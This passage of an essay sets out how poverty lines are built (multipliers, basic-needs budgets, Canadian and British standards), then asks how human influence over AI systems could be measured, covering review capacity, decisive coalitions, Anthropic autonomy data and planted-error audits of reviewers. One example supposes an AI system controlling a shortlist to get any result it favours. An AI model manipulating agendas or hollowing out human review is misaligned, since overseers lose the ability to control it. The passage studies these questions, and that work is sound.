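These conclusions depend on the true count lying between the two bounds. Ravallion and Chen assume that if richer countries apply a different standard, it is a higher one. But a government can also let its line fall behind the cost of an acceptable life, as critics of the American line believe has happened. If many rich countries did this, the fitted line would be too low there, and the true count could be above the upper bound. The lower bound depends on whether $1.90 was enough in the poorest countries.

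The two lines sometimes show opposite trends. In South Asia, according to Ravallion and Chen's 2011 figures, the share of people living on less than $1.25 a day fell from 59 percent in 1981 to 40 percent in 2005, while the share below their weakly relative line rose slightly, from 62 to 63 percent. Whether a smaller share of South Asians was poor in 2005 than in 1981 depends on how much the cost of eating adequately and taking part in ordinary life rose, which neither line measures directly.

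## Budgets for basic needs

A basic-needs budget sets a poverty line by adding up the prices of a list of basic needs. This requires no assumption about how closely the line should follow typical incomes, but somebody has to decide what goes on the list.

### From a list to a line

To price a need such as warm clothing, the designers of a budget first turn it into quantities. A budget might allow one winter coat every three years, so a coat that costs 90 shillings adds 30 shillings a year. Prices should come from shops and landlords near the household, since the same list can cost much more in one city than in another. The total fits only one type of household, so for other types the designers either write new lists or scale the first total up or down. They also have to decide when to review the list.

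Many governments itemise only a bundle of foods and add an allowance for everything else, as do most of the low-income countries behind the World Bank's line. Others, as Ravallion explains, skip the bundle and use a survey to find the total spending at which households meet nutritional requirements on average. This shortcut can mislead. If city households get their calories from meat and country households from millet, city households meet the requirement only at higher spending, so their poverty line is higher even if prices are the same in both places.

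The allowance for other goods depends on which households' spending is used to set it. Suppose the food bundle costs 6 a day. Households that spend 6 in total might put 2 of it towards fuel, clothes and shelter, which suggests they need these things badly enough to eat less. Adding that 2 to the cost of the food bundle gives a line of 8. Households that spend 6 on food alone might spend 10 in total, which gives a line of 10. The second line is 25 percent higher, although both use the same food bundle and the same survey.

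After the first year, the line can change because prices change or because the list does. When both happen at once, it is possible to separate them:

change in the line = (old list at new prices − old list at old prices) + (new list at new prices − old list at new prices)

If a budget's list of items cost 100 last year and would cost 103 today, but a revised list costs 110, then price changes account for 3 of the increase and the revision accounts for 7. A budget whose designers only ever update the prices is a fixed poverty line with its own price index. Once they revise the list, the budget can rise faster or slower than incomes, or fall.

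### Orshansky's multiplier

Mollie Orshansky, the economist at the US Social Security Administration who devised the American line, itemised only food. According to Fisher (1997), in *The Development and History of the U.S. Poverty Thresholds*, she started from the economy food plan, the cheapest of the Department of Agriculture's four. The plan was meant for emergencies, when a family was short of money. She multiplied its cost by three because families of three or more had spent an average of a third of their after-tax income on food in 1955.

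For a non-farm couple with two children, this gave $3,165 a year. The next cheapest plan gave $3,995, or 26 percent more, as The American Prospect (1994) reports. Orshansky calculated thresholds from both plans for 124 types of family. The lower figure was close to the $3,000 that the president's Council of Economic Advisers had used for all families. Orshansky's *Counting the Poor* notes that the Council itself called its $3,000 figure crude.

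The government could also have used the "City Worker's Family Budget", a fully itemised budget priced by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But The Century Foundation, a think tank, notes that this budget described a moderate standard of living, well above subsistence.

In 1969 officials adopted Orshansky's thresholds for 1963 as the country's fixed line. Nobody has recalculated the cost of the food plan or the multiplier since then. The threshold for a couple with two children was $31,812 in 2024.

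### The $140,000 poverty line

Green (2025), an investor, attacked this method in *The Valley of Death*, an essay that spread widely online in November 2025. He called the official line a lie. In the longer version of the essay, he argued that groceries now take only 5 to 7 percent of most families' spending, so Orshansky's principle requires a multiplier of 16 instead of 3. He put the resulting line for a family of four at close to $140,000.

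Green started from the government's simplified 2024 figure of $31,200, which implies a food budget of $10,400. The table shows the poverty line this budget gives with different food shares. The calculations come from *How Not to Redefine Poverty* (2025), by Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

| Share of spending that goes on food | Multiplier | Line for a family of four |
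|---|---|---|
| 42.5% (all food, 1901) | 2.4 | $24,470 |
| 33.3% (Orshansky) | 3 | $31,200 |
| 12.9% (all food, 2023) | 7.8 | $80,620 |
| 8% (food at home, roughly 2023) | 12.5 | $130,000 |
| 7% (food at home, Green's upper figure) | 14.3 | $148,570 |

A multiplier of 16 would give $166,400, not $140,000. AEI gives $171,360, apparently because it starts from a slightly larger food budget. Much of the total comes from a simpler mistake. Orshansky's one third covered all food, including restaurant meals, while Green's 5 to 7 percent covers only food eaten at home. Counting all food lowers the line to about $81,000.

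The remaining problem is in the method. Let F be the cost of the minimum food budget, f what a typical household spends on food, and E what it spends in total. The food share is f ÷ E, and the line is the food budget divided by that share:

z = F ÷ (f ÷ E) = (F ÷ f) × E

The line is therefore a fraction or multiple of typical spending. If the minimum food budget is half of what a typical household spends on food, the line is half of typical total spending. AEI reports that the average household spent about $10,000 on food in 2023, close to the $10,400 food budget, so the updated line is slightly above average total spending. *The $140,000 Question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection and adds that such a method would always count about half the population as poor, however rich it became.

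Orshansky's calculation had the same form, so in 1963 her line was also a share of typical spending. It stopped being one only because officials stopped recalculating it. Updating the multiplier every year would make the line relative again, with an income elasticity close to 1 as long as the minimum food budget and typical food spending didn't change.

Families normally spend a smaller share on food as they get richer, a regularity called Engel's law, which Orshansky knew and wrote about. Green thought the share fell because other costs left less money for food. But in 2023 prices, the average household spent about $10,000 on food in both 1960 and 2023, while median family income rose by nearly $55,000, so families didn't cut back on food to pay for everything else. The updating rule gives odd results. With the food share of 1901, when fewer than one home in ten had electricity, the line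 would be lower than the official one (first row of the table).

The weakness of Green's calculation doesn't make the official line right. Winship argues that any reasonable line will do if it is adjusted only for prices. He cites a study by Richard Burkhauser and colleagues, which takes account of benefits, taxes and employers' health insurance when measuring income. Poverty falls steeply under two very different lines. With the line set so that 19.5 percent of Americans were poor in 1963, the rate falls to 1.6 percent by 2019. With a higher line, set so that 10.5 percent were poor in 2019, the rate falls from 70 percent in 1963.

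This is good evidence that Americans have become better off, but it doesn't settle whether $31,812 still pays for what a poor family needs. A price index measures what goods cost, not whether a family now needs more of them to hold a job or raise children. *The $140,000 Question* makes this point and guesses that a better figure is about $50,000. To replace the guess, someone would have to list what a family needs.

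NewsNation's *Is $140K the real poverty line?* (2025) reports that Green also made a list, budgeting about $136,500 for child care, food, transport, housing and health care. But he treated typical expenses in an expensive part of New Jersey, including $32,000 for child care, as minimum ones. According to the economist Jeremy Horpedahl's *The Poverty Line is Not $140,000*, Green later agreed that $140,000 is not a good national line. The Cato Institute points out that the United States already publishes a second poverty rate, the Supplemental Poverty Measure, which accounts for food, housing, clothing, utilities and regional differences in cost.

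The dispute also shows how unreliable a multiplier becomes in a rich country, where food is a small share of spending. With a food budget of $10,400, a fall in the food share from 34 to 33 percent raises the poverty line by about $900, while a fall from 8 to 7 percent raises it by more than $18,000. Errors in measuring the share have the same effect. As the food share shrinks, a designer therefore has to price more of the other items directly.

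### Canada revises its list on a schedule

Canada's official poverty line, the Market Basket Measure, is set by pricing most basic needs separately. Statistics Canada's *The proposed methodology for the 2023-base Market Basket Measure of poverty* (2025) describes a budget for a couple with a girl of 9 and a boy of 13. The food comes from a nutritious basket drawn up by the health ministry, and the clothing from a 2012 list by two Manitoba organisations that consulted people on low and modest incomes. The family rents a three-bedroom home that needs no major repairs. The budget also includes transport and an allowance for other expenses. This allowance is a fixed proportion of food and clothing costs, similar to Orshansky's method, which used food costs alone.

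Statistics Canada prices the basket separately for 65 regions. Preliminary figures for 2023 put the cost for the family of four at $48,656 in Montreal and $61,621 in Vancouver. For other family sizes, Statistics Canada halves the four-person amount and multiplies it by the square root of the number of people, so a person living alone needs half as much as the family of four.

Between reviews, Statistics Canada updates the components with price indices. For housing, it uses each province's general consumer price index, not a rent index. In tests against rents in the 2021 census, the general index had the smallest average error, and some of the alternatives fluctuated too much. But if rents rise faster than other prices, the line doesn't fully reflect this until the next review.

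The law requires regular reviews, and the agreed interval is now five years. The latest review ended in November 2025. The national rates in the table come from Statistics Canada's *Dimensions of Poverty Hub update, 2023-base Market Basket Measure* (2025), and the provincial rates come from the methodology paper.

| Poverty rate | 2018 basket | 2023 basket |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2020 | 6.4% | 6.8% |
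| Canada, 2023 | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| Ontario, 2023 | 11.1% | 12.3% |
| Nova Scotia, 2023 | 12.9% | 11.5% |

The revision added 269,000 people to the 2023 count, an increase of about 7 percent, although the line for the reference family rose by only 2 percent on average. Many people have incomes just above the line, so a small rise can put many of them below it. The line rose by 10.5 percent in Hamilton, Ontario, mainly because of housing, but fell by 7.7 percent in rural Alberta.

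Both baskets show almost the same trend, with a steep rise between 2020 and 2023. Statistics Canada's *Canadian Income Survey, 2024* (2026) has since put the 2023 rate at 11.1 percent, using revised population figures, and reports a rate of 11.0 percent for 2024. Canada's relative rate, with a line at half the median, is 12.5 percent.

The previous revision came after ten years without a new base and raised the rate by 2.3 points. Statistics Canada expects that reviewing the basket every five years will prevent such large jumps, but users who want a longer trend still have to join series that use different baskets. For them, Statistics Canada publishes an index of change since 2015.

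The latest revision mostly updated the data for the existing standard. The only new component covers a landline, mobile phones and internet access, following a minimum set by the telecommunications regulator. Part of this spending was previously counted under other expenses. The clothing list still dates from 2012 because nobody in Canada has published a newer one.

During the review, many people objected that the rents in the basket were far below what landlords were asking. Statistics Canada agreed that they were lower, but replied that most tenants aren't looking for a home. In the census data, 77 percent of renters hadn't moved within the past year, and those who stay tend to pay less. If the basket used only the rents of people who had moved within the past five years, its housing costs would be 21 percent higher in Toronto and 17 percent higher in Vancouver. The reply is sound for the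 average renter, but the line is too low for a family that has to move and pay the asking rent.

Like the non-food allowances behind the World Bank's line, rents and several other amounts in the basket depend on actual spending, here by families in the second-lowest tenth of incomes. If these families become poorer and settle for less, the next revision can lower the line. Statistics Canada plans to examine whether to keep using this group.

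### Britain asks the public

For the Minimum Income Standard, researchers at Loughborough University ask small groups of people to agree on what a household needs to survive and take part in society, rather than starting from what poor people spend. Each group discusses people in its own situation, such as parents or pensioners. Participants imagine walking through the home of a made-up person instead of talking about their own needs. Experts check the food for nutrition and calculate how much fuel is needed, and the researchers price everything in shops.

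The latest budgets are in the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026). They include rent and, for the two families with children, full-time childcare for a pre-school child and clubs for a primary-school child.

| Household | Weekly budget, April 2026 | Gross yearly income needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single adult of working age | £483 | £31,500 |
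| Pensioner couple | £613 | £33,400 |
| Lone parent with two children | £1,138 | £67,600 |
| Couple with two children | £1,310 | £77,400 |

The researchers follow a four-year cycle. Groups wrote all the lists from scratch in 2024, and the researchers re-priced them in 2025. Thirteen new groups reviewed them in 2026. The researchers will re-price the lists in 2027, and groups will write new ones in 2028. In a review year, an item stays on the list unless a group agrees on a clear reason for changing it.

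The 2026 groups added a video streaming subscription, at £5.99 a month, for working-age adults without children. For pensioners, they added £200 a year for healthcare, such as physiotherapy during a long wait for National Health Service (NHS) treatment, and increased the hairdressing budget. They removed carpets and curtain poles from the budgets for pensioners and families with children because they now expected landlords to provide these.

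They expected this because of a much bigger change. Since 2008, the budgets for pensioners and families with children had assumed that they rented from a council or housing association. The 2026 groups still thought such housing was good enough, but no longer believed that a household could get it within a reasonable time. A lone parent in Cardiff with a disabled son said he had been told to expect a wait of at least eight years. All the budgets now assume private renting, which raised the rent in the family budgets by 50 percent.

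A lone parent with two children needed to earn £60,800 in 2025 and needs to earn £67,600 in 2026. The new assumption that the family rents privately raised the requirement by £7,800. Prices, childcare support and smaller changes to the list together lowered it by £1,000, mainly because the government now pays for more childcare.

The same change hides an improvement for lone parents on out-of-work benefits. After housing costs, their income covered 43 percent of the minimum budget in 2025 and 36 percent in 2026, but the 2026 figure would have been 44 percent under the old housing assumption. Whether their position got worse depends on whether they can get social housing. Families already living in it lost nothing when the groups changed their minds, but those who have to rent privately were never as close to the minimum as the 2025 figure suggested.

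The longer trend is also hard to interpret. Nation.Cymru reports that the number of people in households below the standard rose from 16.5 million in 2008/09 to 25.3 million in 2023/24. Groups rewrote the lists several times during that period, so the count would have changed even if incomes had kept up with prices.

The researchers ask about an acceptable minimum, so they don't claim that the standard is a poverty line. The standard is much higher than the official lines. A single adult needs £460 a week to reach it, using the British government's definition of income before housing costs. The relative poverty line for a single adult was about £289 in 2024/25, and the year and a half of inflation between the two figures explains little of the difference. Nearly everyone below the relative line is also below the standard, but many people have incomes between the two.

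### The cheapest adequate diet

In the British research, people describe ordinary meals and a nutritionist then adjusts them. In *Absolute Poverty* (2017), the economic historian Robert Allen instead starts from nutrients and uses local prices to choose the foods. Moatsos cites this paper in his case against the World Bank's method.

He uses linear programming, a technique for finding the cheapest combination that meets a set of requirements. Let q(i) be the quantity of food i, p(i) its price, a(i, j) the amount of nutrient j in one unit of it, and r(j) the amount of that nutrient a person needs. The problem is to

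minimise the sum of p(i) × q(i) over all foods, subject to: the sum of a(i, j) × q(i) is at least r(j), for every nutrient j

where no quantity can be negative. Suppose a person needs 2,100 calories and 56 grams of protein a day. There are only two foods. A kilo of rice has 3,500 calories and 70 grams of protein, and a kilo of beans has the same calories but 210 grams of protein. Rice costs 10 shillings a kilo. The table gives the cost of three diets that meet both requirements.

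| Daily diet | Beans at 20 shillings a kilo | Beans at 40 shillings a kilo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 kg of rice | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 kg of rice and 0.1 kg of beans | 7 | 9 |
| 0.6 kg of beans | 12 | 24 |

When beans are cheap, the mixed diet costs least, at 7 shillings. If the price of beans doubles, rice alone becomes the cheapest diet, at 8 shillings. A budget with a fixed list of foods would rise to 9 shillings because it would still include beans. In a linear problem like this one, at least one cheapest diet always lies at a corner, where requirements are met exactly, so a computer can find it without checking every possible mixture.

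Allen then adds a separate non-food budget that varies with the climate. The nutritional requirements are the same everywhere and each solution is in local prices, so he doesn't need purchasing power parities to set the lines. He finds much more poverty than the World Bank does, especially in Asia.

The budget depends heavily on the nutritional requirements. If the person in the example needs 70 grams of protein instead of 56, the cheapest diet costs 8 shillings instead of 7. Ravallion points out that these requirements depend on how active people are, so whoever sets the budget has to assume a level of activity. Nutritional requirements also leave out the cost of taking part in social life.

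Another objection is that hardly anyone eats the cheapest adequate diet. People like variety, and few could work out the right combination of foods or find them all for sale. Someone whose income exactly matches the line will probably go short of something. This makes the method more convincing as a lower bound. If a person can't afford even this diet and a few other essentials, it is hard to deny that they are poor, whatever country they live in.

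### Comparable budgets for Europe

The Atkinson Commission wanted the World Bank to publish a basic-needs series beside its international line, and the European Union has tried something similar for its own members. The Joint Research Centre's *Measuring and monitoring absolute poverty (ABSPO)* describes a pilot project that the European Commission began in December 2018. The researchers developed three ways of setting national lines that would represent a comparable standard of living. One uses reference budgets, which are priced lists of goods and services like those behind the British standard.

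According to XpatLoop's *New EC Study Shows Hungary is Poorest EU Member State* (2026), 15.7 percent of the EU population and 31.9 percent of Hungarians fall below the project's lines. The EU figure is close to the relative poverty rate of about 16 percent, but the poor are distributed differently across countries. Under the project's lines, many eastern and central European countries have much higher poverty rates than western ones, whereas a relative line compares people only with others in their own country.

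Menyhert, Cseres-Gergely and colleagues (2025), who carried out the project, report that the pattern of poverty between and within countries changes little with the choice of method. This is reassuring about the calculations, but it is weaker evidence that the lines describe equal standards, because all three methods share the same concepts and data, and an error in those would affect every result.

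When Moatsos replaced these national lines with a single line of $21.82 a day, the number of people counted as poor fell by 82 percent in Finland and rose by 56 percent in Romania. The Finnish line must therefore be higher than $21.82 and the Romanian line lower.

The percentages depend on the starting point. Going from the single line back to the national lines would multiply the Finnish count by more than five but lower the Romanian one by only 36 percent. We would expect this direction if an equivalent life costs more in Finland than in Romania even after converting at purchasing power parity. The alternative explanation is that the Finnish budget describes a better life, but Moatsos relies on the project's claim that it doesn't.

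### Who decides what is needed?

Every poverty line contains what Ravallion calls an "inescapable normative element", which is easier to see in a budget than in a line set at 60 percent of median income, because a budget lists the items it includes. Anyone who thinks a British family doesn't need a car can find the car on the list, work out the total without it, and argue about the reasons for including it.

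Experts can miss what people outside their own circle need. In a group in Bristol, one man wondered whether hair braiding was a luxury. Two women told him it wasn't, and one explained that her mixed-heritage children needed it. The budget for haircuts now covers braiding, which a committee of statisticians could easily have left out.

But the thirteen British groups of 2026 had only about a hundred members in total, and they weren't always consistent. They dropped social housing because people can't get it. Many members also couldn't find an NHS dentist, and one mentioned a price of £800 for a private root canal, yet the budget still assumes NHS charges. If the groups had treated dentistry like housing, the standard would have been even higher. The researchers require each group to give reasons and reach agreement, and later groups check the result. These safeguards make arbitrary additions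 less likely, but the rule that items otherwise stay on the list also helps old decisions stay in place.

A longer list, like a higher national line, may reflect rising expectations or rising costs. The reasons groups give help show which, especially when read with Sen's distinction between what people can do and the goods they need to do it. Families don't need a better home than before, but they pay more for an adequate one because they can't get the cheaper kind. A household's income can also stay the same while a public service it relied on gets worse. A needs budget can capture that loss, which an income line would miss.

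The streaming subscription is harder to classify. One woman in Norwich said she had felt left out when everyone was talking about a series she hadn't seen. If the subscription meets a need to join in conversations with friends, that need is an old one, though meeting it now costs £5.99 a month. Other participants said they could manage with free programmes. The groups decided to include the subscription, and readers who disagree can subtract its cost from the budget.

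## What could take the place of income when human influence is measured

To apply any of these poverty lines, a statistician needs to know each household's income or consumption. Both are hard to measure, but they are amounts of money, and statistical offices have collected data on them for decades. Influence over AI-run systems has no agreed unit, and most of the other tools that poverty statisticians use have no working counterpart for measuring it either.

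| Poverty statistics | Counterpart for human influence | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Income or consumption | How far a person can understand, direct, contest and reverse what a system does | Partial substitutes, such as votes, approvals and interventions |
| Price index | How much more effort the same influence takes than a year ago | Scattered company figures, but no index |
| Purchasing power parities | A rate for comparing influence in different settings | Nothing |
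| Household survey | A random sample of everyone whom AI-run systems affect | Company logs and surveys of one product's users |
| Median | The influence of the person in the middle | Nothing, because nobody has a figure for each person |

Purchasing power parities work because a haircut in one country is much the same as a haircut in another. A claimant's right to appeal against an automated benefits decision is harder to compare with an engineer's ability to stop a coding program halfway through a task. AI companies are closer to having a common measure for their models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a score for how well a model compresses text, which rival companies could share, but this score measures the model and not anyone's influence over it.

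The lack of an equivalent to the household survey for measuring human influence over AI-run systems is a problem of access as well as method. Statistical offices choose households at random, and households cannot delete results they dislike, whereas most evidence about AI comes from the companies that make it. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that data on how far AI has automated AI research depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information".

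Outside researchers don't entirely solve this. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, let the evaluation group METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

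The nearest thing to a household survey is one that Anthropic launched in April 2026 and introduced in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). It asks people how AI is changing their work and what they want from it. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* gives the results for about 9,700 users, but its headline overstates them. About 33 percent said that AI could handle 30 to 60 percent of their tasks, and some of them must have meant less than half. Only 18 percent clearly chose more than half. The survey also covers only Claude users, so it could miss someone whose loan application an AI system has rejected.

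### What an hour of review covers

The missing price index matters most, because without it even a good measure of effort would give the wrong trend. Suppose an employee spends 10 hours a week checking the work of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. If h is the hours spent, r the number of pages the employee can check in an hour and Q the number of pages the agents produce, then

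share of output checked = (h × r) ÷ Q

An employee who reviews 40 pages an hour for 10 hours a week can check half of a weekly output of 800 pages. If the output grows to 6,400 pages, the same 10 hours cover about 6 percent of it, and checking half would take 80 hours. A survey that recorded only hours of review would miss this decline, much as a survey of cash wages would miss inflation.

Something like this has happened at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. (The company's engineers also ship about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, as The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports.)

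These figures are not yet an index, because a price index has to compare like with like, and pages differ in importance. If most of the new pages are routine test results, people lose little influence by leaving them unread, but they may lose a lot by missing one page that changes who can see patients' records. Better tools also increase the amount a person can check in an hour. Wilmers and colleagues report that employees now build such tools and spend time monitoring their agents' work as a whole. A summary may let someone cover ten times as much, but only if it includes what they would have objected to.

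People would also face different rates of inflation, as British households did when energy prices rose. An engineer who runs thirty agents has far more to check than a colleague who runs one, so a single index for the whole company would be wrong for both.

### Measures for the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues propose the broadest set of quantities. For the economy, they start with labour's share of national income, which has stayed at around 60 percent in the United States for over a century. They would add AI's share, counted separately from labour and capital. They would also measure the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between industries that rely heavily on AI and those that rely on people.

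For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content is created mainly by people rather than AI, how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems are, and how ideas spread as AI becomes more common. They would also test how well AI systems can affect people's emotions, write persuasively or invent new ideologies. For politics, their measures include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. They would also measure the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how far voting and other traditional democratic mechanisms still affect what happens.

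Some of these measures would be hard to collect. When a company pays for AI, the money ends up as wages and profits elsewhere, so somebody would have to work out which part of national income to credit to AI. To calculate a fraction of major decisions, researchers would have to agree on what counts as one decision. And a law's complexity may be a poor guide to how well people understand it if they can ask an AI system to explain it correctly.

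A more basic difficulty is that nearly all of these measures are totals or averages for a society, so they resemble GDP more than household income. Labour's share could stay at 60 percent while half the population lost all its influence and the other half gained, so it can't be used to count the people below a line. Another gap, which Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, is that many of these systems have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people. Related projects mostly track AI itself. The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* collects signs of AI's influence over society, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes figures such as capital's share of research spending.

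### Who can decide a vote

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide, to examine who has the power to settle a decision. A coalition is decisive if its members can get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else does. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. The model leads to measures of how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

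In a committee of five people that decides by simple majority, any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions, all made up entirely of people. If the committee gives two AI systems a vote each, a majority becomes four of seven, and there are 35 minimal decisive coalitions. Five contain only people, 20 contain three people and one AI system, and ten contain two people and both AI systems.

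| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | With only people | With only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 people, 2 AI systems | 4 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 people, 6 AI systems | 6 | 462 | 0 | 1 |

People still have five of the seven votes in the second committee, but three people who agree can now lose to the other two and the AI systems. In the third committee, AI systems have replaced two of the original members. The minimal coalitions are the same in size and number as at the start, so the change is visible only in their composition. In the last committee, all five people together can't pass anything without an AI system's vote, while the six AI systems can pass whatever they agree on.

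Moon and Boudreaux call the loss of human seats disenfranchisement and the gain of AI seats AI enfranchisement. They also describe agenda control, in which AI systems influence which options people get to vote on. This can be powerful even when every voter is human. Suppose the original five people must choose between a park, a school and a road:

- Two members prefer the park, then the school, then the road.
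- Two prefer the school, then the road, then the park.
- One prefers the road, then the park, then the school.

The park beats the school by three votes to two, the school beats the road by four to one, and the road beats the park by three to two. An AI system that chooses which two options go on the shortlist can therefore get any result it is set up to favour. A count of the ten coalitions that can win the final vote would show no loss of human influence. To detect the loss, an analyst would have to treat the shortlist as part of the decision.

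The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This is not a reliable warning sign by itself, because a human jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, the whole jury. The danger depends on who belongs to the coalition and whether anyone can change the rule.

Coalitions are the most precise substitute for income so far, and unlike labour's share, they can give a figure for each person, such as the number of minimal coalitions that person belongs to. But they don't measure how much a decision matters, so there is no obvious way to add up a person's influence on a parish council and in a national election. They also capture only formal power, so a committee member who always votes as an AI system recommends counts as much as one who reads every document.

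Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) suggests tracking simpler trends: how often people override an AI system's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making.

### What Anthropic has counted

Some figures of this kind already exist. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, an agent that writes software and by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead approve everything automatically. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did it in more than 40 percent. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

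The study gives reasons to doubt that either figure shows a loss of influence. Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so there may have been less to correct. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often than new users did, in about 9 percent of turns instead of 5 percent. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The increase from 20 to 40 percent also compares levels of experience, not years, and people who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the beginning.

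An intervention isn't always an exercise of control, either. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions). In 17 percent of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and people wanted to change what they had asked for in only 5 percent.

The study also sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built with Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them. That is an upper limit, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes marked a person as involved when none was. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones. Since the sample consists of actions, an agent that takes a thousand actions counts a thousand times as much as an agent that takes one. Price indices are similarly biased towards households that spend a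 lot.

Averages can hide important changes here too. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Agents do the most without asking anyone during these long turns.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced measures of its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Claude led 26 percent of research and development work in August 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company will publish the measures regularly. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical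 metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that an AI system that leads rather than collaborates makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take.

This share is a closer measure of influence than a count of approvals, because it concerns who makes the important choices. But it can fall while the number of projects people lead grows. If people once led all of 100 projects and now lead 74 percent of 200, the number they lead has risen from 100 to 148. Whether they have lost influence depends on whether the projects Claude leads affect the ones people lead.

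### Adoption and control

The main objection to such figures is that people can use AI without losing influence to it. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who let AI write all their code are not necessarily disempowered in any important sense, and that many would be glad of the help. One reply compares AI to a musical instrument. A composer with a piano can write music they couldn't work out with their voice alone, so the instrument adds to what the composer controls.

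Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Experts also got more work out of each instruction. Boudreaux says his own agency has grown in many ways, since he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make. But he writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries he would tend to accept whatever it gave him.

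The objection works well against measuring lost influence by automatic approvals, the share of code that AI writes or the number of AI users, because all three would rise if AI simply became a better instrument. It applies less strongly to the 26 percent figure, because a composer whose piano chose which piece to write next would have given up some influence.

The objection is less convincing against labour's share of income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies take account of people partly because they need people's work and taxes. If that need disappears, people lose bargaining power even if each of them can do more with AI than before. A worker can therefore gain control over a task and lose influence over the employer in the same year. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as a research priority, so they don't claim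 to have solved the problem for their other measures.

### Testing whether people are in control

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests several ways to supplement adoption figures, including interviewing people who use AI. Anthropic did something similar in August 2025, when it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. It found both hope and concern about how AI was changing their work (Anthropic, 2025). Interviews can show whether people feel able to refuse a suggestion and whether they understand what they approve, which logs don't record. But people can't report options they never saw, and their expectations affect their answers, as they do when researchers ask people what income they would need to avoid feeling poor.

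Another suggestion is to test whether people can predict how a system will behave. Researchers could show a caseworker 50 benefit claims, ask what the system will decide about each, and compare the answers with its actual decisions. The post contrasts an artist, who can carry out a particular idea for a picture, with someone who prompts an AI system for images and mostly picks from what comes back. But prediction is only part of influence, since a claimant may correctly predict that a system will reject every appeal and still be unable to do anything about it.

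Mathematical definitions of power generally look at what someone could bring about, but the post describes a hypothetical AI system that gives someone a remote control for the whole universe without explaining the buttons. The owner could bring about almost anything, yet has very little influence in practice. Measuring influence therefore requires measuring how well people understand their options as well as what those options are.

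The most practical proposal is for an auditor to plant errors among the decisions a human reviewer checks and count how many the reviewer rejects. Suppose two reviewers each approve 98 percent of an AI system's decisions, but one catches 18 of 20 planted errors and the other catches two. The second reviewer's approval is little more than a formality. With 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches five could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent, so an auditor would need many more to follow a trend from year to year.

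A commenter on the post, who has written a paper on failures of human oversight, warns that planted errors tend to represent the failures auditors already expect. Planted errors also don't reveal problems in the institution around the reviewer. A hospital might be slow to act on a fault its staff correctly reported, or avoid responding at all for fear of liability. An auditor could partly address this by recording whether the reviewer noticed the error, whether the decision changed, and how long the change took.

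The objection about adoption doesn't apply to the detection rate, which doesn't depend on how much AI people use. If a better tool helps reviewers catch more errors, the rate rises. The objection doesn't apply to the composition of minimal coalitions either, since a committee member who uses AI to prepare for a vote doesn't give the AI system a vote. Both measures are needed because the coalitions only show who could decide, and planted errors test whether those people are really deciding. If one of the five committee members approves everything an AI system recommends, an accurate count would give that member's vote to the system.

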